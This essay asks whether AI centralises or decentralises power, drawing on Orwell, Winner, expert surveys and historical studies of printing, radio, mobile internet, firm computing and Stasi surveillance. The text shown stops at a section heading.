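# Does AI centralise or decentralise power? A comparison with mass surveillance

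## What does it mean to say that a technology centralises or decentralises power?

Writers on technology and politics have long sorted inventions by whether they spread power or concentrate it. They expect some inventions, such as the rifle or the solar panel, to spread it. The standard example today of one they expect to concentrate it is mass surveillance, the routine observation of a whole population rather than only named suspects. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been placed in both groups. Some critics regard it as more centralising than any earlier technology, while some enthusiasts think it will give ordinary people abilities that only firms and governments used to have. Many scholars reply that the effect depends on institutions rather than on the technology itself.

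A technology centralises power if its spread gives a few actors a larger share of power than they would hold without it, and decentralises power if its spread gives them a smaller share. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the technology. If a country grows more autocratic in the same decade that its police adopt face recognition, those two facts alone do not show that face recognition caused the change.

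Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

### Power, ownership and use

Power is the ability to get done what one wants, even when others resist. An actor's absolute power is what it can do, and its relative power is how that compares with what its rivals or rulers can do. Claims about centralisation are about relative power, which can easily fall while absolute power rises. For example, a tenant who can now draft a competent legal letter in a minute has gained absolute power, but may have lost relative power if the landlord can draft a thousand of them.

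There are also different kinds of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) separates economic power, epistemic power (influence over what people know and believe) and authoritative power, and treats AI as a fourth party alongside people, states and enterprises. An actor can gain one kind of power while losing another. For example, a state may keep all its legal authority while recommendation systems shape public opinion faster than officials can respond.

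Most confusion, though, comes from conflating three things that can each be concentrated or dispersed: ownership of a technology, use of it, and the political power that results. The history of ad blockers, the browser extensions that stop advertisements from loading, shows how much the three can differ. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces that history. Volunteers maintained EasyList, the standard list of what to block, and anyone could read it or copy it and keep a different version. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. In ownership and use, ad blocking was about as decentralised as software gets.

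However, extensions work only through the interfaces that a browser offers, and in 2019 Google announced a redesign of Chrome's. Extensions had been able to inspect and cancel each network request as it happened. Under the new design, they must give the browser a limited set of rules in advance, and the browser applies them. Google did not ban ad blockers, and it defended the change on grounds of security and speed. Developers disagree about how much the change weakened ad blocking, and dissatisfied users can still move to Firefox, which kept the old interface. Power is therefore only partly concentrated. Volunteers still control the lists, but one company, itself a very large seller of advertising, has the final say over what an extension may block in Chrome. Counting users or owners is therefore not enough to determine which way a technology moves power. Gamba and colleagues find a similar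 split in the history of spam filtering, where inboxes got much better while the organised capacity to contest the filtering rules collapsed.

### Orwell's rule

The best-known attempt to predict from a technology itself whether it will centralise or decentralise power is George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945. Orwell proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, whereas when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

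Whether a technology centralises or decentralises power depends on who can make or obtain it. Workshops almost anywhere could produce the flintlock musket, and Orwell thought its mix of simplicity and efficiency had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it and smugglers could move it, so Boers, Bulgars and Abyssinians could at least put up a fight. After that, he argued, every military development favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the backward one. By his count, five states could wage large-scale war in 1939, and three in 1945. He therefore wanted people to ask how hard the atom bomb was to make. Because only three or four countries could make it, he expected a few super-states that could not conquer one another and were secure against revolt at home. He thought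 a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism, so he did not equate decentralisation with safety.

Orwell wrote that a simple weapon gives claws to the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that people who repeat his rule often drop. A cheap device that a government can cheaply jam, trace or outgun does not change the balance of power. The rule also applies only to the "dominant" weapon. Suppose that anyone can run a modest AI model at home, but whoever has the best model wins contests between citizens, firms and states. Then the frontier model is the dominant weapon, and under Orwell's rule AI favours the strong, as the battleship did, however many people own the modest version.

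The evidence for the rule is thin. Orwell gave a handful of cases from the history of war and conceded that there would be exceptions, but didn't list them. The rule also applies poorly beyond weapons. Radio sets are neither very expensive nor hard to get, yet Orwell remarked in the same essay that radio had ended up insulating nations from one another, when people had expected it to bring them together.

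### Winner's two categories

Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, focused on how people organise themselves around their tools more than on price. He argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics are small in scale, depend on human skill, and are directed by the craftsman or farmer who uses them. They are weak but durable. Authoritarian technics, which he dated to the first kingships of the fourth millennium BC, are immensely powerful but unstable. Their earliest machines were made up of people, organised into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies. Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of his age. He thought the modern version won consent through a "magnificent bribe", in which everyone shares in the goods but almost no one shares in the control.

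Mumford also argued that the danger to democracy came from human compulsions older than the wheel, not from any specific invention. This leaves readers with two lists and no method for deciding which one a given machine belongs on.

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner tried to supply the method. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and described two ways in which a technology can be political.

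In one kind of case Winner describes, a technology's design settles a dispute, or decides who gains an advantage, when a different design could have led to a different result. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory at a cost of about $500,000. They made worse castings than the old process, at higher cost, and the firm abandoned them after three years. But unskilled men could run them, and by then McCormick had got rid of the skilled moulders' union. Winner thought technologies could also have such effects without anyone intending them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even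 as output rose, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanisation. Two people who studied the case explicitly said that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

Winner's other category is the inherently political technology, which requires or strongly favours one kind of political arrangement. Changing the design of such a technology makes no significant difference, so the important decision is whether to adopt it at all. Winner distinguished a stronger and a weaker version of this claim. In the stronger version, a technology *requires* certain social conditions as a practical, though not logical, necessity. His example is the argument that anyone who accepts nuclear power plants also accepts a scientific, industrial and military elite to run them. In the weaker version, a technology is *strongly compatible* with certain conditions but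 does not require them. For example, advocates of solar energy argued that it suits a democratic society because it makes most sense in small, dispersed installations that local communities can understand and manage.

A further distinction, which applies to both, is whether the conditions are internal to the technical system or extend to the society outside it. Winner's plainest case is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command whatever regime owns it. That condition is internal, and he wrote that democracies must work to keep it from spreading into the rest of political life. He thought such spread was a real possibility with plutonium fuel, because the fear of theft would justify security checks, wiretaps and informers well beyond the plant. Several democracies have since run reactors and kept nuclear arsenals for decades and remained democracies, which counts against the most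 sweeping version of his worry. The internal claim still holds, since no country commands its warheads by popular vote.

Winner used his categories more cautiously than many who borrow them. He doubted that solar power was inherently democratic and expected its effects to depend on the specific hardware and institutions. He also accepted that some parts of a technological system may be flexible and others intractable. Later writers have loosened the scheme further. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes a graded scale from the sociologist Jenny Davis. On this scale, an artefact may demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action, and may do so differently for different people, as when a low bridge allows cars but refuses buses.

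### Objections and replies

Winner argues that a technology's design can affect who holds power before anyone uses it. The tomato harvester's size and price, for example, shut out small farmers however it was used. Many people would reject this because they see technology as a neutral tool and think only its use matters. That belief also has political effects, because it makes people who object to a particular machine look like opponents of progress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) takes up this observation in a study of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. The historian Melvin Kranzberg took a middle position in his first law of technology, which says that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) applies this law to AI, but it attributes the lack of neutrality to the ways people choose,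 or are coerced, to develop and use AI, which concedes much to the next objection.

One view is that society shapes technology, so an analyst who wants to understand power should study owners, laws and classes. Winner accepted this as a corrective to the idea that machines develop by an inner logic and then mould society, but replied that, taken literally, it suggests that technical things do not matter at all. Sociologists of science took this view further. Bernward Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) summarises two of them. For Bruno Latour, the power of a thing lies in its connections with other things and people, which change. For Steve Woolgar, what Winner presented as the definite effect of a technology is one contestable account of it among several. Latour also doubted that anyone can infer a designer's intention from a design. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), he gives the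 example of the back stairs in Haussmann's Paris, which architects put in to keep servants apart from the bourgeoisie and which students later used. In a 1993 paper that Longo and Coeckelbergh discuss, Winner answered that such critics had opened the black box of technology and that the box was "remarkably hollow", because they took no evaluative stance towards technical systems and ignored how those systems alter the commitments of an age.

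Comparing the same technology in different settings can partly settle whether its effects on power come from the technology itself or from its surroundings. The atomic bomb has a chain of command under every kind of regime, so the regime is probably not what produces that chain of command. If the same AI system concentrates power in one country and leaves it dispersed in another, the difference is mainly due to institutions.

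The last objection is to the facts of Winner's most famous example. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the master builder of New York's roads and parks, Winner wrote that Moses had made some two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from Jones Beach. Joerges found that Caro's account rested on two interviews, one with a regional planner almost half a century after the event. Parkways across the United States barred buses and lorries anyway, and visitors could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. The historian Kenneth Jackson, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, says that "Caro is wrong" and attributes the height to cost. But there is some evidence for Caro's account. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021), Thomas Campanella, a historian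 of city planning, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that the clearances on Moses's road were substantially lower. This is consistent with the story but does not show why Moses built them that way.

The bridges are therefore weak evidence, and anyone who cites them as established fact is overstating the case. Joerges called them Winner's only immediately plausible example of a designer building a social intention into an object. That seems too harsh, given McCormick's moulding machines. Even if Joerges is right, the harvester example doesn't depend on anyone's intention, and the argument about inherently political technologies doesn't depend on Moses.

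### Three claims about AI

With these distinctions in hand, the assertion that AI centralises power turns out to cover three claims of very different strength:

- AI *must* centralise power: wherever it spreads, and under whatever laws and owners, a few actors end up with a larger share.
- AI *tends* to centralise power under most institutions: a society can avoid the result, but only with unusual arrangements or sustained effort.
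- AI centralises power *under present conditions*: with today's costs, owners and laws, it is having this effect.

The "must" claim corresponds to Winner's "requires", and one clear counterexample would refute it. The "tends" claim corresponds to "strongly compatible". A few exceptions would not refute it, but supporting it takes comparisons across many settings, which are scarce for a technology this new. The claim about present conditions is the easiest to support and the quickest to go out of date, since a fall in prices or a new law could make it false. If AI must centralise power, the only important decision is whether to have it, whereas if it does so only under present conditions, people can argue about those conditions.

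People often use evidence for the weakest claim to support a stronger one. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) states that AI "by its nature, tends toward centralization" because models often need huge amounts of data and computing power, which large corporations typically control. The need for these resources may well be part of AI's nature, but corporate control of them is a fact about the present economy.

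### Where people have placed AI

The investor Peter Thiel, who founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the debate its slogan at Stanford University on 31 January 2018: "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" (Stanford News, *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, 2018). By "crypto" he meant cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. He later explained that he had called AI communist because it is centralised (Mind Matters, *Peter Thiel at COSM*, 2021). He made a milder claim in a 2023 interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt, *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines*. He granted that technology is in some ways neutral and that much depends on how humans use it, but held that a technology can still lean politically, and that AI tends towards centralising and monitoring data. His main example was China, a single country whose government had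 ample reasons unrelated to AI to watch people.

Academic writers cover the whole range of views on whether AI must centralise power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to saying that it must. It describes AI's advantages as compounding in a way that systematically eliminates competition, and the resulting concentration as nearly impossible to reverse. At the other end, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says the consequences depend on who owns the infrastructure, how markets work and what regulators do, as well as on technical capability. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) holds that AI-based decision systems can reinforce hierarchy or support participation, depending on their design.

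Scholars who apply Winner's categories directly also disagree. Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, argue that AI in government is inherently political, because it needs data, expertise and infrastructure that draw public bodies into partnerships with private firms. They think AI calls for a more horizontal form of governance, and they see a danger that power will shift from the state to its suppliers. Longo and Coeckelbergh think Winner's example of a bridge is a poor model for algorithms, because a bridge stays as its builder left it, whereas a social media algorithm is constantly recalibrated, so its politics remain indeterminate. Gamba and colleagues treat AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, as a case where the politics depend on design choices that are still open. An industry-run foundation in which user organisations have no formal standing is already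 settling the protocols that govern what agents can do, but its choices are not yet fixed.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity, at 3.47 on a five-point scale, though the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so the exact rank means little. On average, the experts who rated it gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. When the whole panel picked their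 top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, which put it second, behind weapons and cyberattacks.

These figures measure worry among people who study AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and have no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues report especially sharp disagreement over risks with no historical base rate, including this one. Their definition also combines the concentration of power, the concentration of resources and rising inequality. One participant cited as proof the share of the S&P 500 index held by its ten largest companies, 38% by that person's count, but conceded that it might be a bubble. That share is volatile, and it measures ownership rather than power. The panel's estimate of catastrophic harm fell from 18% to 11% on the assumption that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Such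 efforts might reduce the harm without dispersing any power, but if the panel had been convinced that AI must centralise power whatever anyone does, it would have had less reason to expect them to help so much.

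## Have past technologies had the political effects people expected?

AI is too new to have a long record, but older information technologies have one. Economists have estimated some of their political effects, usually by comparing places that received a technology early with similar places that received it late or not at all. If a technology inherently centralises or decentralises power, its effect should stay in the same direction when its owners, its content or the surrounding laws change.

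### Printing and the Reformation

Martin Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". The Catholic Church had welcomed printing too. It was among the printers' biggest early customers, buying ordinances, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and many monasteries took in printers. Historians have long argued over whether the Reformation needed the press.

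*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) tests the link using data on 756 cities in central and western Europe. In the raw data, about 30% of the cities that had a press by 1500 were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35% of the rest. But printers tended to go where there were readers, often to the seats of bishops, and these cities were slow to leave the Church. Rubin therefore needed a factor that affected whether a city had a press but did not otherwise affect its religion. He chose distance from Mainz, where Johann Gutenberg had built the first European press with movable type around 1450. A small circle of printers kept secret the mix of metals needed to cast the type, so printing spread outwards from Mainz as Gutenberg's associates moved. Using distance from Mainz, Rubin estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6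 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. The published version (Rubin 2014) puts the 1600 figure at 29 points or more.

These huge effects depend a good deal on the method. When Rubin only controls for a city's size, location and institutions, he finds no effect in 1530, 9.4 points in 1560 and 11 points in 1600. In an alternative calculation in his appendix, the 1600 effect is negative, though not statistically significant. The 1560 finding looks the most reliable, but the effect could be anywhere between a tenth and nearly a half.

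The effect probably came through pamphlets. Reformers wrote pamphlets of around eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide and easy to read aloud to people who could not read. Moving books between cities was extremely costly, according to an LSE summary of later research, so texts spread mainly when a printer in the next town reprinted them, and many towns had only one printer. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) uses printers' deaths as a source of chance variation in competition between a city's printers, and finds that competition predicted what they printed. A related paper, *Media, markets and institutional change*, finds that competition helped Protestant ideas most where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords, perhaps because a lord could pressure one printer more easily than several.

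It is less clear that printing spread power to ordinary people. A city that accepted the Reformation generally stripped the priesthood of its privileges and then seized or destroyed the Church's wealth. Rubin notes that in many places the city fathers or the prince had welcomed the reformers to strengthen their own position against the Church. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, trace the state's role as a provider of public goods to laws that German cities passed in the same century, as Protestants and Catholics competed. Rulers who banned or licensed presses also used them. Henry VIII's government ordered every English parish church to obtain a Bible in English, and the title page of the 1539 edition shows the king handing out copies. Printing helped to break up the Church's very large concentration of power across Europe, which in many territories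 weakened the ruler's main rival.

### Radio under two governments

Radio offers a cleaner test, because control of German radio changed hands while the transmitters stayed in place. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tracked the Nazi vote in 958 districts through five parliamentary elections between 1928 and 1933. They calculated each district's radio reception using the transmitters' location and power and the terrain the signal had to cross.

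German radio avoided politics until 1929. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, then began to broadcast political news slanted in its favour and kept the Nazis almost completely off the air. On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and the Nazis took over the stations. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

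Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled it and increased the vote once the Nazis did. Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2%. They estimate that without radio in early 1933, the party would have won 41.0% that March instead of 43.9%. That 2.9-point difference is roughly a quarter of what the party gained between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933.

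The Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings during the 1933 campaign. This repression would distort the estimate only if it was worse where radio reception was better, which is possible because reception was best in and around the big cities. But the study compares each district with itself over time and finds no effect of radio on outcomes from before the political broadcasts began, so differences between town and country alone are unlikely to explain the reversal.

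Radio's effect also depended on listeners' existing views. In the later 1930s, it increased how many Jews the regime deported, often after neighbours had denounced them, and how many anti-Semitic letters people sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was strongest in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, some of which had seen pogroms during the Black Death. In towns with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect.

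Radio was not politically neutral, because under both governments a few people spoke and millions listened, which benefited whoever ran the stations. In 1933 the people running them changed. In Winner's terms, broadcasting with a few powerful transmitters may well be strongly compatible with central control, but the technology does not determine whether the people in control are democrats.

### Mobile internet and censorship

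The internet lets listeners reply, and around the time of the Arab uprisings of 2010–2012 enthusiasts called it a "liberation technology". Sceptics replied that it also made propaganda and surveillance easier. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) looked for the internet's political effect worldwide by combining maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. 3G was the first generation of mobile network on which people could freely browse the web and share video from a phone.

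Over the decade, 3G reached a further 39% of the population in an average region. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who saw the government as corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. The effect is modest but seems real. Approval did not start to fall before 3G arrived, and the older 2G network, which carried calls and texts, did not lower it. Lightning provides a further check because it damages mobile equipment and slows network construction, especially in poor countries. In those countries, approval tended to fall in regions with little lightning, where 3G spread faster, and to rise in those with more.

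The effect varied between countries. Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but had no effect on their confidence in government. Where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone, confidence fell by more than average. In the eight least corrupt countries in the data, including Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval, presumably because people found that their government was better than they had thought, or at least better than those of other countries.

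In Europe, the loss of confidence also affected elections. Using 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, Guriev and colleagues found that ten years of 3G expansion reduced incumbent parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. It raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6 points, but did not help other opposition parties. Populists lost votes in the same way once they were in government. Mobile internet thus weakened whoever was in office, and to that extent it had a decentralising effect. Whether power ended up less concentrated also depends on how the winners governed, which voting figures don't measure.

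Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether censorship works simply by blocking the news. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to a control group or to a group that got 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing the "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites in China. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with the tools to visit Western news sites.

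Giving students in China tools to bypass internet censorship had little effect by itself. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Encouragement led students to read those sites, and they continued after it stopped. By the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for uncensored access themselves. They were also more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about China's economy. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that they were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

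The news did not spread far between students either. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students had free access. The model also predicts that the information would reach the whole student body if every student had both free access and the encouragement. It leaves out any government response, and students in Beijing are not typical of China, so neither prediction deserves much weight. The experiment itself gives firmer evidence that people in a censored country may have a technology that could inform them and still not use it for that.

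The two internet studies differ in that 3G affected opinion in uncensored countries without anyone paying people to read the news. A plausible explanation is that finding political news took less effort there. On an open network, people come across political stories among messages from friends, whereas a student in Beijing had to leave the sites she normally used and look for them.

### Two technologies in one

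The direction of radio's and the internet's political effects depended largely on who controlled the content. Within a firm, where the owner stays the same, two parts of what most people call "information technology" can still have opposite effects. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two jobs. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide matters of war and peace because consulting the government at home took too long. Now that ambassadors can consult it quickly, they decide very little. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because medical information is easy to look up.

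In the model behind this, firms use a hierarchy to economise on knowledge. Workers face problems ranging from common to rare. The firm trains them to handle the most common ones, up to a point *z* on a scale from 0 to 1, and they take the rest to a manager. Workers decide more for themselves when *z* is higher. Training someone to handle the whole range of problems costs *a*, and training them for part of it costs proportionately less. Each problem taken to a manager uses *h* of the manager's time, and a manager costs the firm a wage *w* plus training.

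Suppose the firm considers raising *z* a little. The extra training costs it *a* per unit. In return it saves the managers' time that those questions would have taken, which depends on how often such problems come up, *f(z)*. The firm stops where cost and saving are equal:

*a* = *h* × *f(z)* × (*a* + *w*)

Since the rarer problems lie further up the scale, *f(z)* falls as *z* rises. The two results follow from this:

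- If communication gets cheaper, *h* falls. Asking costs less, so there is less reason to train workers, *z* falls, and decisions move up to managers.
- If information gets cheaper, *a* falls. Knowing costs less, so workers learn more, *z* rises, and decisions move down.

To illustrate the size of these effects with made-up numbers, let *f(z)* be 2(1 − *z*), *w* be 1, and *a* and *h* both be 0.25. Workers then handle the most common 60% of problem types. Halving *h* cuts that share to 20%, while keeping *h* at 0.25 and lowering *a* to 0.11 raises it to about 80%.

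Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction on roughly 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked who decided on hiring, new products and marketing, how much the managers could invest without permission from headquarters, and whether workers set their own pace and divided up the tasks. The researchers matched the answers to separate records of each firm's software. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that puts orders, stocks, breakdowns and finances into one database. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Both groups had less autonomy where the firm had an intranet, a private network that links its sites.

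Firms that already delegated a lot may simply have bought different software. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used two influences from outside the firm: its distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of planning software is based, and differences in telecommunications prices between countries. Both made the results stronger. The pattern also counts against two rival theories. Databases and intranets should both decentralise if computers mattered because they help plants coordinate with one another, and both should centralise if computers mattered because they let headquarters see what is going on.

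It is unclear how far this carries over from firms to politics. Headquarters can take back the autonomy it gives a plant manager. The model also assumes that the people at the top want problems solved at the lowest cost, but a ruler who fears rivals may refuse to delegate even when it would save him money. In an extension of the model, if a machine takes over the routine problems, the workers' share of decisions shrinks while the managers' stays the same. An AI system can make knowledge easier to acquire, make it easier to report to headquarters and automate routine work all at once, so this theory gives no single prediction for its effect.

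### From mainframe to personal computer to cloud

Over sixty years, computing as a whole has moved in both directions. In the 1960s a mainframe cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, one company, IBM, dominated the market, and users handed their jobs to an operator and waited for the results. These were the computers that Mumford had in view in 1964. (The computer scientist Boaz Barak has compared today's AI with this period.)

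Then chips became cheap. In 1975 hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800, a computer kit, for under $500. IBM released a personal computer in 1981 for about $1,600. It built the machine mostly from standard parts and left Microsoft free to license the operating system to others, and rivals were soon selling compatible machines. People could now run whatever programs they liked without asking an operator. But much of the control moved from the hardware to the operating system, and by the late 1990s Microsoft supplied more than 90% of the operating systems on compatible machines.

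The second turn came with fast networks. In 2006 Amazon began to rent out computing power over the internet, at first for ten cents an hour. A student could now use a data centre she could never have afforded to build, but Amazon owned it and set the terms. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks moved to other hosts and supporters copied the site widely, so the cables stayed online. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell most cloud computing.

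Bloom and colleagues' distinction fits this history fairly well. Cheap processors moved computing onto people's desks, and cheap communication pulled much of it back to the centre. The evidence is weaker than for radio or 3G because it consists of prices and market shares, which don't directly show shifts in political power. The return to the centre is also incomplete. An ordinary phone is far more powerful than a 1960s mainframe, so users have kept most of the computing power they gained in absolute terms, even as a few companies have gained much more.

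### Features that recur

Four features help explain why these technologies centralised power in some settings and decentralised it in others. They come from a handful of well-studied cases, so they are better used as questions to ask about a new technology than as laws.

Orwell's test, the minimum cost of use, is unreliable by itself. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, ordered the mass production of an affordable radio, and the regime exempted more and more people from the licence fee. The share of German households with a set rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938. Each cheap set extended the reach of the people who ran the stations. The low cost of pamphlets was more useful because people could afford to produce them in a small workshop as well as to read them.

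A chokepoint is a stage of production or distribution held by so few actors that whoever controls it controls the whole technology. Chokepoints can disappear, and new ones can form. Gutenberg and his assistants had a monopoly on printing for about a decade, but by 1500 sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press. In computing, IBM's hardware stopped being a chokepoint once rivals copied it, but the operating system became one. A technology's chokepoint in its first years is therefore poor evidence of where its chokepoint will be twenty years later, or of whether it will have one.

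Control over distribution can change hands quickly. In the second half of 1932, the German government merged the regional broadcasters and placed them under the Ministry of the Interior, which ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler became chancellor within months and inherited this system. A government that centralises control to keep extremists out risks giving them that control if they later take power.

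The last factor is the counter-measure, which Orwell called an "answer". The Catholic Church found one to the Protestant pamphlet and won back many Austrian cities in the later sixteenth century. The Chinese government uses the Great Firewall to counter the web, and the tools that Chen and Yang handed out let people get around the firewall. At the time of the experiment, these tools cost between nothing and $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated them. The government sometimes cut off the cheaper services during the annual session of parliament, which suggests that it could have blocked far more. Chen and Yang think it held back because many businesses needed the tools, so citizens had a counter-measure partly because the state tolerated it.

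## How does mass surveillance concentrate power, and what limits it?

Radio helped whichever government ran the transmitters, and mobile internet weakened incumbents mainly where they left it uncensored. Mass surveillance seems to centralise power more consistently, since it rarely, if ever, empowers the people being watched. But to gain power over people, a government also has to be able to use what it collects about them. Even if it records every conversation, it still has to work out who is speaking, what they mean and which of them to act against, and then act.

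The best-documented case of mass surveillance before AI is East Germany, a communist state from 1949 to 1990. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, opened letters, tapped telephones and recruited citizens to report on one another. People did nearly all of this work by hand, so the surviving files show how surveillance can help a ruler and how much labour it used to take.

### From watching to obedience

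Surveillance produces power in steps: data collection, identification, analysis, target selection, enforcement, and the self-censorship that follows. A large central actor has an advantage at each step, but for different reasons.

To collect data, a state needs access, which it can take for itself or compel others to give. Polzin (2015), in *Staatssicherheit* (ed. Daniela Münkel), describes how the Stasi kept its own rooms in every letter-sorting office in East Germany. The rooms were called Department 12 of the post office, and ordinary postal workers could not enter them. Stasi staff took letters out of the mail, steamed them open by machine and tried to return them within twelve hours. This generally broke East German law, but the offence of violating postal secrecy applied only to postal workers, so no court could convict a Stasi officer of it. Governments today can often order a phone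 company to hand over its records.

A recording is of little use until someone links it to a person. A shopkeeper may not know who his camera has filmed, but a police force that also holds passport photographs, vehicle registrations and the names of phone subscribers can find out who the person is and where he lives. Each register makes the others more useful, so whoever can combine the most registers has the advantage. Some large companies can also link records to people, because their customers log in under their own names, but only a state can oblige a whole population to register.

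Analysis means working out what the material contains and whether it matters. Until recently this required people, and even the Stasi didn't have enough of them. By the late 1980s it could listen to at most 4,000 domestic calls at a time. The department responsible had just over 1,000 staff, which Polzin reports was far too few to maintain the equipment and evaluate the recordings.

The centre benefits from secrecy when it chooses whom to pursue. Roger Engelmann explains in the same collection that Stasi investigators kept two files on a suspect. One held the evidence for the court, and the other held internal letters and informers' reports, including those from informers planted in the suspect's cell. Stasi rules forbade investigators to show the internal file even to the prosecutor who was supposed to supervise the case. People who do not know why an official has picked them out cannot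 correct a mistake or warn others who fit the same description.

The state's advantage is greatest in enforcement, because it has the police and the prisons. The Stasi could in practice veto the appointment of the prosecutors and judges who handled its cases. It also ran its own remand prisons, where many prisoners did not see a lawyer until the investigation had ended. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) cites historical evidence of less visible penalties: universities turned away students suspected of opposing the regime, employers refused critics promotion or dismissed them, and critics' relatives regularly got into trouble too.

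Once people know that such penalties exist, many restrain themselves, so the state no longer has to watch them all the time. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design, relied on this effect, since inmates could not tell when a guard was looking. In one East German joke, a man loses his telephone for slandering the Stasi by saying, on the telephone, that it was tapping his line. The fear could exceed the danger. *Participatory Repression* (Bruce, 2014) notes that people who refused to become informers suffered no consequences, but they could not have known this beforehand.

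Self-censorship also occurs in democracies. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American and British agencies were collecting.

The weakest step in mass surveillance limits how well the whole process works. Software that understands every message is useless to a police force that cannot obtain the messages, and a ruler cannot make use of a perfect list of dissidents if the police will not arrest them.

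### The labour behind the Stasi

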